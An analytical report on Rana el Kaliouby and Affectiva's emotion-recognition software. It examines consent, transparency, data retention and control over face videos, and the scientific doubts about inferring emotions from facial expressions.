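# Rana el Kaliouby on consent, privacy and data ethics in emotion recognition

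## Who Rana el Kaliouby is and what principles they set out

Rana el Kaliouby is an Egyptian-American computer scientist who co-founded Affectiva, a Boston company whose software infers people's emotional states from their faces and, in later versions, their voices. Such software is generally called emotion recognition. El Kaliouby and Affectiva call it Emotion AI, and use the same name for the products that contain it. Advertisers use it to learn how viewers respond to a commercial, and carmakers want it to detect drowsy or distracted drivers. The software analyzes recordings of people's faces, often made at home or at the wheel, and el Kaliouby has long argued that companies should collect these recordings only with the person's knowledge and agreement.

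### Career and company

El Kaliouby studied computer science at the American University in Cairo and came to the subject through *Affective Computing* (1997), in which MIT professor Rosalind Picard argued that computers need emotional as well as cognitive intelligence. El Kaliouby then did a doctorate at Cambridge on software that reads facial expressions. El Kaliouby told MIT News in 2014 that the training data consisted of only about 100 expressions from photographs, most of them exaggerated, so a program trained on a "humongous" surprised face would miss a mildly surprised one. The solution was to record very large numbers of ordinary people. El Kaliouby said in the Brainfluence Podcast's *Girl Decoded with Rana el Kaliouby* (2020) that by April 2020 Affectiva had analysed over nine million facial responses from 90 countries, a scale that requires a great many people to consent.

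Picard and el Kaliouby met in Cambridge in 2004. Hackford (2020), in *Reading Your Face*, an article for the Computer History Museum, recounts that the National Science Foundation turned down their first joint grant application as "too ambitious", and that they built the system anyway and applied again. El Kaliouby joined the MIT Media Lab in 2006. An early prototype there was a wearable camera for autistic people. It read the face of the person the wearer was talking to, not the wearer's own, and gave advice through a headset, such as "This person is bored". Companies that saw the work kept proposing other uses, the lab's director pressed the two to start a business, and in 2009 they founded Affectiva.

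Affectiva began with market research, recording recruits through their own webcams as they watched advertisements. The advertising group WPP became both an investor and the largest customer. Picard stopped working at the company day to day in 2013, and el Kaliouby moved from chief science officer to chief executive in May 2016. Smart Eye, a Swedish competitor, bought Affectiva in June 2021 for about $73.5 million, and el Kaliouby served for a time as Smart Eye's deputy chief executive. Affectiva's publications since the sale therefore give the position of a Smart Eye subsidiary, and attributing that position to el Kaliouby requires separate evidence.

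As of late 2026, el Kaliouby is co-founder and managing partner of Blue Tulip Ventures and host of the podcast *Pioneers of AI*, according to a biography from the podcast publisher Masters of Scale. Blue Tulip invests in young companies building "human-centric AI". Its other founder is Gabi Zijderveld, formerly Affectiva's marketing chief. *Pioneers of AI* began in September 2024.

### From a camera image to an emotion label

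In a TED talk, *This app knows how you feel* (2015), el Kaliouby demonstrated the software on an iPad with Cloe, a volunteer from the audience. On the screen, a white box settled around Cloe's face, dots followed the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth, and a green bar rose with each smile. *AFFDEX SDK* (McDuff, Mahmoud et al., 2016), a paper el Kaliouby co-wrote, explains how this kind of software works. An SDK, or software development kit, lets outside developers build the analysis into their own products.

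The program first looks for any face and draws a box around it. It then locates 34 landmarks inside the box, and ignores the box if its confidence in them falls below a threshold. The landmarks define the region to examine. The program converts the pixels there into a description of texture that records roughly which way the edges between light and dark run in each small patch. Classifiers use this description, which captures wrinkles and folds, to score each of a set of facial movements from 0 to 100. The classifiers were trained on tens of thousands of images that human experts had coded.

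The movements come from the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. The system assigns a number to each visible facial movement, called an action unit. Action unit 12 pulls up the lip corners, and action unit 4 draws the eyebrows together. El Kaliouby counts about 45 action units. The 2016 kit scored thirteen of them, plus a smirk, which it treated as a lip corner pull on one side only.

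The program scores emotions last. It combines the movement scores, using a scheme that Friesen and Ekman devised for the purpose, into seven more scores from 0 to 100: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and contempt. When Cloe smiled, her smile score rose and her joy score followed. When she made a disgusted face, el Kaliouby asked her to wrinkle her nose, which is action unit 9. The program does all this about ten times a second on a phone and thirty times on a laptop, so one minute of laptop video can yield 1,800 sets of scores. The toolkit's successor, *AFFDEX 2.0* (2022), relies mainly on deep learning and adds sentimentality and confusion, but it also reports action units alongside emotions.

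A trained human coder can check whether the muscles raised the lip corners, a movement called action unit 12. But translating that movement into a word for a feeling is "less well understood", as el Kaliouby conceded in a 2019 interview, Should This Exist?'s *Software that detects how you feel*. Some researchers dispute whether faces reveal feelings at all.

Face identification software compares a face with stored faces to work out whose it is, which none of the steps above does. Affectiva relied on this difference. In MIT Technology Review's *When our devices can read our emotions* (2019), Zijderveld said of the people in its database, "You're not a named individual," and added that the data were "for the most part" anonymous. The argument works better for the derived data, meaning the scores, than for the face video they come from, because scores for joy and brow furrow don't name anyone,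 while a friend or a face identification program could recognise the face in a webcam recording. The derived data could also include demographic details, since the 2016 kit classified gender and, by March 2017, the company's classifiers covered age and ethnicity. The scholar Andrew McStay, drawing on more than 100 interviews with people in the industry, law and policy, accepts developers' claim that their products identify no one and asks what privacy problems remain. El Kaliouby's position implies that some do, because the call for consent has never depended on whether the software identifies people by name.

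### The reason for special care, and four principles

El Kaliouby gave the reason most directly in *Rana el Kaliouby*, a 2020 interview with the marketing magazine Contagious. Data on people's emotional and cognitive responses, el Kaliouby said, are very personal, "sometimes even as personal as it gets". El Kaliouby then gave a business reason, which was that the company had to make privacy and consent core values to build trust and encourage people to share such data. Both motives recur throughout the rest of this report. They usually lead to the same decisions, but they conflict when a customer will pay for data on people who haven't been asked for their consent.

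The principles lie scattered over years of talks, articles and interviews, and they come down to four:

- Opt-in and informed consent: a company records nobody until that person knows what it will collect and why, and has freely said yes.
- Transparency: the company explains in plain words what it collects, how it uses the data and who can see them.
- Control by the person recorded: whoever is in front of the camera can switch the analysis off, has a say in who receives the results, and gets something of value in return.
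- Shared industry standards: companies, governments and researchers settle common rules, so that protection does not hang on the conscience of one firm.

El Kaliouby has worded these principles much more firmly at some times than at others. The 2015 TED talk mentioned consent as a fact about the database, whose 2.9 million face videos came from people who "agreed to share their emotions with us". El Kaliouby acknowledged a potential for abuse but judged that the benefits "far outweigh" it, and proposed no rule. El Kaliouby mentioned control only as a hope that Cloe might one day share a live stream of emotions with anyone Cloe chose.

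Two statements from March 2017 are harder to reconcile. In a question-and-answer post on Affectiva's blog on the 3rd (Affectiva, 2017), el Kaliouby wrote, "Everything we do is opt-in." In a World Economic Forum article, *Computers can now read your emotions*, el Kaliouby wanted people "to have the option to opt out or turn off" the sensing. These are opposite defaults, since a person who does nothing stays unrecorded under opt-in but may be under analysis all day under opt-out. A possible explanation is that the article was about apps, games and robots that outside developers had built with the SDK, and those developers, not Affectiva, decided what the user saw before the camera came on. But the blog post also promised that all processing happens on the device, which fits the SDK better than Affectiva's cloud-based advertising tests, so the post was not clearly limited to the company's own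 recordings.

By 2019 el Kaliouby was saying, in an interview with Should This Exist?, that a customer that licenses the technology "cannot use it for use cases where people are not consenting". The fullest statement of el Kaliouby's principles came in *Girl Decoded*, a 2020 memoir written with Carol Colman. Publishers Weekly found the book "uneven" but thought its professional message sincere. El Kaliouby returned to privacy repeatedly in the interviews that accompanied the book, telling the Brainfluence Podcast that April, "Everything we do is consent-based." Hackford reports that at a public event in May, el Kaliouby insisted that consent from everyone the algorithms analyse is non-negotiable. This is the broadest version of the principle, since it covers every person in front of a customer's camera as well as Affectiva's own recruits.

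Also in 2020, el Kaliouby explained why control matters, telling Contagious that technology companies own the data and can exploit it in all sorts of ways, while the person who supplies it is left asking "What's in it for me?" Consent alone does not answer that question, because a person can freely agree to a bad deal.

Affectiva, as well as el Kaliouby, called for common standards. MIT Technology Review reported in February 2019 that the company was lobbying for industry-wide rules to make emotion tracking opt-in. While still running Affectiva, el Kaliouby asked for "thoughtful regulation" in an Ahram Online interview, *Rana El-Kaliouby says emotional AI is a multi-billion-dollar industry*, and wanted companies, governments and academia to shape it together.

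### Where the principles come from

Much of this was familiar at MIT before Affectiva existed. Picard's Affective Computing group at the MIT Media Lab publishes a policy for its own experiments. Participants must be willing and informed, and may withdraw consent at any time. They can have their data deleted on request and hold "absolute authority" over the release of anything that would breach their anonymity. In a second part, on the systems the group builds, the researchers pledge to keep identifying information apart from emotional information, to develop algorithms in real time without storing sensitive data, and to share data only under protocols that require informed consent.

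The current text cites an essay from 2020, so the group must have revised it long after el Kaliouby left, and we cannot tell from it alone what the founders took with them. Its foundations are much older: the Belmont Report of 1979 and the US federal rules on informed consent in research. The policy is more demanding than the slogan "opt-in" in one respect, because it also covers withdrawal and deletion after recording starts, when the person may have had second thoughts and the company already holds the video.

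A firmer link is a short paper from 2004, two years before el Kaliouby joined the lab. Reynolds and Picard (2004), in *Affective Sensors, Privacy, and Ethical Contracts*, started from the observation that whoever designs an emotion sensor makes moral choices on the user's behalf: which emotions it will recognise, who will see the results, and what they will do with them. They worried, among other things, about a US defence research programme that emphasised sensing people without their knowledge or consent. They drew their remedy from contractualism, the view in moral philosophy that a principle is sound only if one can justify it to each person it affects. Applied to design, this means the designer should state those choices openly, as the terms of a contract, and let the user accept or refuse.

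They tested the idea with an online questionnaire. Each participant read four scenarios in which a computer detected joy, anger, sadness or excitement and passed it to a website that recommends music or news. Half the participants, chosen at random, also read a contract with each scenario. The contract listed who would have access to the emotional data, what the site would use it for and how the sensors worked. It also included a promise of anonymity and a request to imagine a month of use in which the system had behaved exactly as the contract said. Of 125 responses, 64 were complete, 33 without the contract and 31 with it. On a scale from 1 (privacy "completely invaded") to 7 ("completely respected"), the average rating was 2.6 without a contract and 3.4 with one.

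Reynolds and Picard report this difference as highly significant (F = 14.57, p = 0.0002), which probably overstates the evidence. Their effect size, 0.48 standard deviations, produces an F of that size only if each person's four answers count as independent observations, 256 in all. Answers from the same person tend to be correlated. With 64 independent observations, the same effect would give an F of about 3.7, just short of the usual threshold for significance, and the correct value should lie somewhere in between. The contract also combined disclosure, a limit on use, anonymity and a month of proven good behaviour, which no real user has as evidence when first deciding. The experiment can't show which of these people valued. Participants were not asked to sign the contract either, so the experiment tested openness about terms more than consent itself.

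Even with the contract, the average stayed below the midpoint of the scale. Comfort rose slightly but not significantly, and people's willingness to use the system did not differ significantly. This hardly matters for el Kaliouby's moral argument, since people deserve to know the terms whether or not knowing changes their minds. It matters more for her commercial argument, because if openness makes people feel better treated but no more willing to take part, a company cannot count on it to bring in more recordings. The study was small and used imaginary scenarios, and the authors wanted the next test to use real sensors.

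## How Affectiva asks for consent

Affectiva first tested its approach to consent on a large scale in spring 2011, on a public website. In *Crowdsourcing Facial Responses to Online Videos*, McDuff, El Kaliouby and Picard asked whether people would let software record and analyse their faces without being paid, and whether webcam footage from ordinary homes would be good enough to use. The site offered three amusing Super Bowl commercials, for Doritos, Google and Volkswagen, each 30 to 62 seconds long. It ran for 54 days, and Forbes.com promoted it on the first day.

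### The 2011 experiment, step by step

A visitor first chose a commercial. The site then asked for permission to record through the webcam and to let Affectiva and MIT use the face video for internal research. The commercial played only if the visitor agreed to both. The site also asked to share the video with other researchers, but visitors could refuse this and still take part.

During the commercial, the webcam footage went to a server, where software scored each frame for smiling. Viewers could stop at any point, and if they did, the server immediately deleted their video. If they watched to the end, the webcam switched off and a message told them it was off. They could then answer three short questions, and within about five seconds they saw their only reward, a graph of their own smiles beside the average for other viewers.

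MIT's committee on human subjects approved the procedure before the launch, and participants' right to stop and have their video deleted followed its rules. So at least some of the protection came from university research ethics rules, which companies don't usually have to follow in commercial tests.

For each completed viewing, the server kept the face video, the start time, the choice of commercial, any answers to the questions and the viewer's IP address. The researchers used the IP addresses to map viewers' locations. They wrote that they had no identifiable information from the viewers. This is hard to accept, because a face video shows the person and an internet provider can often match an IP address and a time to a subscriber.

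### How many people agreed

| Stage | Number | Share of visitors who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors who clicked a commercial | 16,366 | 100% |
| Had a webcam and a suitable computer, and opted in | 7,562 | 46.2% |
| Finished the experiment | 5,268 | 32.2% |
| Usable face videos | 3,268 | 20.0% |

At least 46.2% of the visitors who were able to take part agreed to do so. The exact share is unknown because McDuff and colleagues do not separate visitors who refused from those who dropped out because they had no webcam. It would be 46.2% if every visitor had the right equipment, and 66% if only 70% did. The figure is much weaker evidence about the general public, because the researchers didn't know how many people saw the site and left without clicking, and anyone who disliked the idea of a webcam could have left at that point.

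The last row of the table counts videos, not people, and one person could watch several commercials or repeat one. *Affectiva-MIT Facial Expression Dataset (AM-FED)* (McDuff, El Kaliouby and colleagues, 2013) reports the missing total of 6,729 videos from the 5,268 people who finished. The researchers kept a video only if the software could find a face in at least 90% of its frames, and 48.6% passed. Even the figure of 5,268 people is uncertain because, according to the earlier paper, the number of distinct viewers was unknown.

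Viewers ticked the option to share 489 of the 6,729 videos, or 7.3%. The researchers labelled 242 of those, about half, by hand, frame by frame, which was too laborious to do for all of them. These 242 videos make up the AM-FED dataset, which the researchers released to others with the viewers' consent. They also equal 7.4% of the 3,268 usable videos, but that percentage is not the rate of consent, and its closeness to 7.3% is a coincidence.

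The 7.3% is a better measure of consent than the 46.2%, because it is a share of people who all had a working webcam and had already agreed to be recorded. For more than nine videos in ten, the viewer did not agree to share the recording with outside researchers. Some viewers presumably objected, and others may have skipped the option without thinking about it. If the site had combined all three permissions into one request, it would have lost participants or gained the right to share videos from people who did not grant it when asked separately.

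### Who is missing from the data

When people choose whether to join a sample, those more willing to join are overrepresented. This self-selection distorts results when willingness is correlated with what is being measured. Suppose half the population is outgoing and smiles at a commercial 80% of the time, while the other half is reserved and smiles 40% of the time. The true average is 60%. If 60% of the outgoing people opt in but only 20% of the reserved ones do, the volunteers will smile 70% of the time. Adding a million more volunteers on the same terms would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 10 percentage points too high.

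In the 2011 experiment, the right to stop may have added to the problem. About 30% of those who opted in did not finish, and people who disliked a commercial had more reason to leave. Of the 1,770 answers to the question about liking, only 164, or 9%, were "not my thing". The commercials were popular, so the low figure may mostly reflect what viewers thought, but we can't tell from this experiment. The sample's imbalances in region and gender were easier to see. About 65% of the usable videos came from North America and just over 1% from Africa, and women were the main subject in 34.3%.

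Affectiva later recorded people in many more countries, which widened the geographic range of its data but still left out people unwilling to be recorded. The host of *Should This Exist?* said in 2019 that the four billion frames used to train the company's software all came from people who had consented. If people who refuse have different faces or habits of expression from those who agree, the software may read their expressions less accurately, and this is hard to check without recording them.

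### Customers who preferred not to ask

Asking for consent can make the research worse, and some of Affectiva's early customers objected to it for that reason. In a 2012 HuffPost interview, *Affectiva's Emotion Recognition Tech*, el Kaliouby recalled them saying that if people knew about the recording, "either they'll opt out or it'll affect their experiences". Opting out could leave a self-selected sample. People may also act differently on camera, which McDuff and colleagues conceded might have happened to some extent in their own experiment.

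El Kaliouby said Affectiva was "always adamant" that customers tell people up front and have them sign a consent form. This is her own account, and it leaves open whether Affectiva lost any customers over this requirement. She also said that people very quickly forgot the camera was on. Some had been recorded in their bedrooms.

That is reassuring for the research but not for consent, because someone who has forgotten the camera won't think to stop it. The site never showed viewers the picture from their own webcam, which could have reminded them. A one-minute commercial limits how much a forgotten camera can record. But according to Kluger (2015), in *The New Tool for Marketers*, Affectiva also tested hour-long television pilots, which give viewers more time to forget the camera.

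### Three sentences and three choices

Affectiva's commercial tests followed the same order as the 2011 experiment. In an early interview with the trade publication AdExchanger, the company said a participant clicked on an ad and answered a request to opt in before the camera came on. Darrow (2015), in *Computers can’t read your mind yet, but they’re getting closer*, reports a similar account from Zijderveld, who called the process strictly "opt in". To take part, people had to agree to a survey and then turn on their webcams.

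By 2020, el Kaliouby was also asking whether people understood what they had agreed to. She complained to Contagious that many companies ask for consent in "pages and pages of terms and conditions", which leave people unsure what the company collects and who can see it. She said Affectiva also had the legal text but simplified it into three sentences. In her example, Affectiva told people to turn on the camera and explained what would happen next and who would have access to their data.

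The three sentences accompany the legal text rather than replace it. People are much more likely to read them than the legal text, but this helps only if the legal text permits nothing that would surprise someone who had read only the three sentences. Three sentences also leave little room to explain how long the company keeps a video or whether it will use the video to train software.

Pang (2022) describes a form with three choices in *How Transparency and Consent Can Build Trust in AI*, a post on Affectiva's blog from the year after Smart Eye bought the company. People can take the survey with the camera on, take it with the camera off, or leave. Affectiva asks at the start of the study, separately from the terms and conditions, and the camera cannot start unless they agree.

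The second choice is the main improvement on 2011, when refusing the camera meant missing the commercial. People who want to complete a survey, perhaps because it pays, can now do so without handing over a face video, so those who accept the camera do so more freely. The form could also help researchers detect self-selection, because they can compare the survey answers of people who accepted the camera with those of people who refused. Pang gives no figures for how many people choose each option. Affectiva supplies the form and its wording but works through research agencies, so the protection also depends on the agencies using the form as intended.

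### Cameras in public places

These procedures all assume a person at a screen who can read and answer a question, which isn't the case for shoppers or sports crowds. In 2015 the company best known for analysing these groups was Emotient, a rival in San Diego. Its chief executive, Ken Denman, told Kluger that it collected data "in the wild", from shoppers in malls or crowds in arenas. Haynes (2015), in *Startup Analyzes Faces In Digital OOH Crowds*, reports that Denman defended the practice to Advertising Age that May by saying that Emotient analysed crowds only in aggregate, usually in places that already filmed people, and kept the derived data but discarded the images.

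A news summary from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, mistakenly attributes this defence to Affectiva and calls Denman its chief executive. Mueller (2014), writing for the University of California San Diego, also identifies Denman as the head of Emotient. El Kaliouby took the opposite position that spring, telling Kluger that Affectiva's founders had decided at the start that "subjects would always have to opt in". In April, Marketplace's *Smile, we're analyzing how you're feeling using videos* (2015) reported that the company had avoided anything without a clear opt-in.

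Within two years, Affectiva's software was analysing shoppers too. In January 2017 Cloverleaf, a retail technology company, announced shelfPoint, a strip of digital displays for the edges of supermarket shelves. According to MarTech's *Cloverleaf’s new grocery shelf displays watch shoppers, track their emotions*, a sensor captured the nearest shopper who stood within five feet and looked at the display. It reduced the shopper's face to a set of points, from which Affectiva's software estimated emotion, age, gender and ethnic group.

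According to VentureBeat's *This device from Cloverleaf and Affectiva tracks your emotional reaction to products* (2017), the display could also recognise a shopper who came back within 24 hours. Cloverleaf's chief executive, Gordon Davidson, told VentureBeat that the system kept no pictures and would never be able to identify anyone. But to recognise returning shoppers, it had to distinguish their faces from other shoppers' faces, even if it didn't store their names.

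Affectiva promoted shelfPoint on its blog that June, when el Kaliouby had been chief executive for a year. Affectiva's *Partner Spotlight* (2017), written after a conversation with Davidson, explains that "the process must be passive" and that shoppers shouldn't have to subscribe or do anything differently, which rules out opt-in. Less than four months earlier, el Kaliouby had written on the same blog that everything the company did was opt-in. Both can be true only if her claim didn't cover Affectiva's customers, yet the company was advertising what this customer had built. Davidson told MarTech that sales had risen 37% in a pilot, but credited the display itself, and there was no evidence yet that the emotional or demographic data made any commercial difference.

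A second case came in 2018 at The Open, the golf championship. The technology company NTT DATA mounted cameras on top of a huge screen to read the expressions of the spectators watching it, and used the results to help pick out the most exciting moments of the tournament. Affectiva's *Driving Emotional Engagement* (2018) says that the company's software ran on site and stored scores, not images, which kept the project within European privacy law. It does not mention asking the spectators for consent. Denman had given a similar defence three years earlier.

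Lawyers were divided on whether that defence works. For *Empathic media and advertising*, McStay (2016) asked a European Commission official about street advertisements that read faces. The official thought they needed no consent if nobody could link the information to a person, directly or indirectly. Ashley Roughton, a London lawyer, replied that consent is always required because identification is always possible. For example, if only one person stood in front of the advertisement that day, all the data would be about that person. Another lawyer, Timothy Pitt-Payne, thought shops were a harder case than billboards, because a system that registers gender and reacts to each shopper singles people out. All three spoke in 2015, before the EU's current data protection law took effect. Cloverleaf launched its shelves in the United States.

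The defence has less support from the public. In 2015, McStay asked 2,068 people in the UK about outdoor advertising of this kind, and 50% rejected it outright while 33% accepted it only if the data were anonymous. In *Emotional AI, soft biometrics and the surveillance of emotional life*, McStay (2020) found broad support for opt-in consent among companies, regulators and campaigners, except in retail and advertising, two of the industries Affectiva was selling to.

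### Why the default matters

Opt-in and opt-out give the same result for people who notice the camera, understand what it does and act accordingly. They differ for people who are busy, confused or unaware, because only opt-in leaves them unrecorded. If sharing had been the default in the 2011 experiment, viewers who skipped the sharing option through inattention would have counted as agreeing. The public dataset could then have been many times larger, even though no viewer had changed their mind.

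Opt-out also requires the person being recorded to learn that there is a camera, find the control and use it before the analysis happens. A supermarket shelf with a passive sensor may have no such control, in which case the only way to refuse is to shop elsewhere. In November 2022, after the sale to Smart Eye, el Kaliouby said in From Day One's *How we can bring emotional intelligence to technology* that people should know a camera is there and should agree to it. A sign on the shelf would let shoppers know about the camera, but it wouldn't obtain their agreement.

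The opt-out wording in El Kaliouby's March 2017 article still has some merit. She predicted in the same article that Emotion AI would be everywhere, "running in the background". Asking permission each time the camera starts is reasonable for a one-minute commercial, but it would be maddening on a device that senses emotions all day. An off switch also lets people change their minds after agreeing. Without an initial request, though, it protects only those who know to look for it. The 2011 site asked for permission first and let people stop later.

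Shops can ask for consent too. Darrow describes the Smile Sampler, a machine that the chocolate maker Hershey was developing with Affectiva and another partner, which would give a treat to anyone who smiled at it. This was close to opt-in, because shoppers had to smile on purpose and got something in return. But the machine also used another company's face recognition to stop people collecting treats all day, and smiling for a chocolate doesn't clearly mean agreeing to that. Cloverleaf could have asked for a similar gesture, but it wanted shops to know their customers as well as online retailers do, and its sensor would probably have missed most of them if it had needed their permission first.

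## What people are told and what control they keep

A viewer in an advertising test may be on camera for only a minute, but Affectiva can keep the recording for much longer. The company explained what it does with face videos in two documents from July 2022, a year after Smart Eye bought it. Its *Privacy Policy*, dated 14 July, covers the whole company. Pang's blog post on advertising tests, which describes the three-choice consent form, appeared the next day.

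### One face video after consent

Suppose someone taking a research agency's survey agrees to turn on their camera and watches a commercial. Software finds their face and scores its movements. Affectiva says it keeps these scores separate from anything that could identify the person. It can't do this with the face video, because the video is personal by nature, as the company acknowledges in its policy.

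Pang writes that the system collects no names, addresses or dates of birth with the video, and that the participant IDs it receives are encrypted. The system takes age, gender and ethnicity from people's survey answers, whereas earlier Affectiva software estimated them from the face. The policy is less reassuring, since it allows for the possibility that customers forward identifying information and that recordings carry metadata such as their location. Both accounts may be accurate, because Pang describes only advertising tests.

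The agency and the advertiser see much less than Affectiva does. They never receive the face videos, only a dashboard of averages for everyone who opted in, which they can break down by survey answers. An advertiser might learn that women smiled less near the end of an ad, but not which women. Pang gives no minimum group size, though, and an average of two or three people would hide little about each person's reactions.

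By default, Affectiva uses face videos to train its algorithms as well as to analyse reactions to the commercial. Pang's form lets people refuse the camera, but none of its three choices lets them accept the analysis but refuse the training. Affectiva makes a separate request only occasionally, when it wants to use videos for broader research or experiments.

In a later post, *Unlocking Human Insights*, Affectiva counted 14.7 million face videos and said it was still using its data to train algorithms and develop new features. One recent addition was a measure of attention that drew on Smart Eye's eye tracking. If a video from 2012 helped train that measure, the person in it could hardly have known about this use when they agreed.

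People may not have expected anyone to watch their videos either. Smithsonian magazine's *Smile, Frown, Grimace and Grin* (2015) reports that trained observers had coded facial movements in hundreds of thousands of Affectiva's videos. The videos averaged about 45 seconds, and coding each one took five times as long. Affectiva mentions training in the 2022 policy but doesn't say that people watch the videos.

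Participants can ask Affectiva to delete their face videos. This is a right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and Pang says the company extends it to participants worldwide. But Affectiva removes the video only after the project and its analysis are complete, so the person's reactions may still count in the results. In the 2011 experiment, by contrast, the server deleted the video immediately if a viewer stopped early. Under the policy, Affectiva may also keep some personal information for legal proceedings, audits or settling accounts. Deleting a video would not remove what the algorithms have already learned from it, and Affectiva does not promise in either document to remove that.

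Unless someone requests deletion, the policy sets no time limit for keeping face videos. Affectiva says only that it may delete information about individuals when the purpose for using it no longer exists. Since one of the purposes is training, the purpose may never cease to exist.

Like most companies, Affectiva must also disclose personal information when public authorities lawfully request it for national security or law enforcement. But it also reserves the option to share information when it investigates suspected fraud, threats to someone's safety or violations of its own terms of service, and it doesn't require a request from the authorities to do so.

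### Whether a newer policy applies

In January 2025 iMotions (2025), a behavioural research company that Smart Eye also owns, announced that it would fully integrate Affectiva's Media Analytics business under its own brand. Affectiva's website still carried the July 2022 policy in mid-2026, and iMotions' *Privacy Policy* (2022) is dated 22 June 2022. Both predate the integration, so participants can't tell from either one which company is now responsible for their videos.

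iMotions is more explicit about consent. It treats the recordings as biometric data, makes the data controller responsible for obtaining consent, and tells people that they can withdraw it at any time. But it may continue to process the data after that if it has another purpose for doing so, and it may keep anonymised data for longer to improve its service. For passers-by who end up in a recording by accident, it doesn't rely on consent at all. The controller must instead put up a visible sign and blur their faces immediately afterwards.

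The most recent of these documents, iMotions' *Data Processing Agreement* (June 2023), makes the customer, as controller, responsible for ensuring that participants consent and know how their data will be used. Affectiva had divided the responsibility in much the same way.

### Where control weakens

Pang writes that Affectiva wants to "empower everyone to take charge of their data". The policy makes a narrower promise: "You are in control of whether or not you give us personal information". Once people have given that information, much of their control over it depends on the customer.

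Affectiva says it has "no direct relationship" with the people in most face videos, because its customers or their clients recruit them and agree terms with them. It generally treats the customer as the data controller, the party responsible for the data under EU law. Affectiva would then be a processor, which handles data on the controller's instructions. Oddly, the policy says Affectiva will give people access to their own information only "with consent of our customers". A reasonable explanation is that a processor shouldn't release a client's data on its own authority.

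Even so, someone who wants to see their own recording may need permission from a company they have never heard of. People in the EU have a legal right of access, which the controller can't refuse just because it doesn't want to help. Affectiva also promises to give Californians information about themselves if they make a verifiable request. Pang extends deletion to everyone else but makes no similar promise about access, so people elsewhere can have a video deleted but have no assurance that they can see it first.

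Training doesn't fit this arrangement well. A controller decides why and how to use personal data. Affectiva trains its algorithms on face videos to improve its own product, so it looks like a controller for this use, whatever its role in the advertising test. The policy doesn't address this, which leaves people unsure whom to ask if they object.

Affectiva's agreements with customers can also override the policy's general rules on how the company uses personal information and how long it keeps it. Participants have no obvious way to read those agreements, so they can't be sure which rules apply to their video, even if they study the whole policy. The company encourages customers to meet or exceed its own data protection standards, which is weaker than requiring them to.

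Affectiva sometimes recruits people itself. On an undated sign-up page, it asked "friends of Smart Eye and Affectiva" to take part in webcam studies to help improve its AI. These volunteers deal directly with the company and know from the start that it wants to improve its software. Affectiva could also ask people in advertising tests whether they want to help improve its AI.

People have the least control when someone else supplies the video. In autumn 2015 Affectiva launched a cloud service that analyzed recordings uploaded by customers. Smithsonian magazine suggested that its users might include a job candidate worried about looking anxious and an airline searching hundreds of video applications for a convincing smile. The candidate would choose to be analyzed, but the airline's applicants might never learn that they had been.

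On a 2019 episode of *Should This Exist?*, el Kaliouby said customers couldn't use the technology on people who weren't consenting. On the same episode, the host, Caterina Fake, ran Affectiva's iPhone app on television footage of a BBC interviewee and of the presenter and finalists at Miss Universe 2015. Fake didn't mention asking any of them for permission. The demonstration was harmless and used famous clips, but it shows that a licence can do little to protect people in existing footage.

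Analyzing video on the phone can avoid some of these problems, because a video that never leaves the phone can't end up in a company's database. iMotions advertises "stronger privacy protection" for an Android version of Affectiva's SDK that works this way. The app's developer still decides what to tell users and what to do with the scores.

### Value in return

In her 2020 interview with Contagious, el Kaliouby described a "power asymmetry" between technology companies and the people whose data they hold. She wanted to "rebalance" it "a little bit" by giving people something valuable in return.

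She had made a more optimistic version of the argument to Smithsonian magazine in 2015. She predicted that devices would have an "emotion chip" and apps useful enough to outweigh people's concerns about sharing the data, though she thought users should always have to opt in. She compared this to location services. People had worried that these would track them all the time, she said, but now "we'd all be lost without Google Maps on our phones".

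The comparison with location services is a good prediction of how people might behave, but a weaker argument that they would be in control. People who depend on a map may still object to what else the company does with their movements, and their dependence may even reduce their control by making it harder to refuse. Location services also give users an immediate benefit from their own data, while an advertising test mainly benefits the advertiser. Participants in the 2011 experiment got a graph of their smiles.

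Giving people a benefit in exchange for their data makes the exchange fairer. Control means being able to refuse, see what the company holds, and later stop the collection or have the data deleted. People can have the benefit without control, or control without the benefit. For example, a survey company could pay well for a video and keep it forever.

El Kaliouby's argument works best when people can easily leave. If an app has to keep offering something useful or lose its users' data, they have some power over it. That power is weak once a company has collected a video and trained on it. Affectiva describes its 14.7 million face videos as "18 years' worth of data". If that is their total running time, the average is about 39 seconds. Losing one such video would make almost no difference to the company, so a single participant has little power to negotiate better terms.

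### If the software gets emotions wrong

To give informed consent, people need to know what a company will infer about them as well as what it will record. This is difficult if the inferences are unreliable. The best-known case against their reliability is a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four co-authors. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Members in the Media*, the association commissioned the review from scientists with different theoretical views, who spent two years examining more than 1,000 studies.

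In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues asked whether facial movements are reliable and specific enough to diagnose an emotion. They focused on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, and cited Affectiva among the companies claiming to read emotions automatically. They found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance. But expressions of the same emotion vary a great deal between cultures, situations and individuals, and the same expression can accompany different emotions or none, as when someone scowls in concentration.

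A signal can be better than chance and still usually wrong. Suppose that, in 1,000 moments of video, viewers are angry in 50 and scowl in 15 of those. They also scowl in 95 of the other 950 moments, because they are puzzled or concentrating. Scowling is three times as common when people are angry, yet only 15 of the 110 scowls, or 14%, indicate anger. In this invented example, software could detect every scowl correctly and still be a poor detector of anger.

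Affectiva's training method leaves the same gap. Emotion Researcher's *Emotion Recognition ≠ Emotion Understanding* points out that Affectiva's human coders labelled images for signs of disgust without knowing what the people in them felt. Software trained on those labels can learn to reproduce them, but this doesn't show that either the coders' labels or the software's output correctly identifies the feeling.

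Barrett's view has changed little. In 2021 she and colleagues published a study of photographs of professional actors portraying detailed scenarios. Northeastern Global News' *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements* reports that the actors used different expressions for the same emotion and similar expressions for different ones. In the same outlet's *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (30 November 2026), Barrett maintains that context matters and that machine learning hasn't settled the century-old debate about how to classify emotions.

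According to the article, emotion recognition software rated the Mona Lisa 83% happy in 2005. Ten years later, Affectiva's director of research, Daniel McDuff, tried the company's software on the painting for Smithsonian magazine. It found no genuine smile, only lip movements that possibly suggested discomfort. McDuff warned that the software works best on moving faces, so this isn't a fair test of its accuracy, but the two results can hardly both be right.

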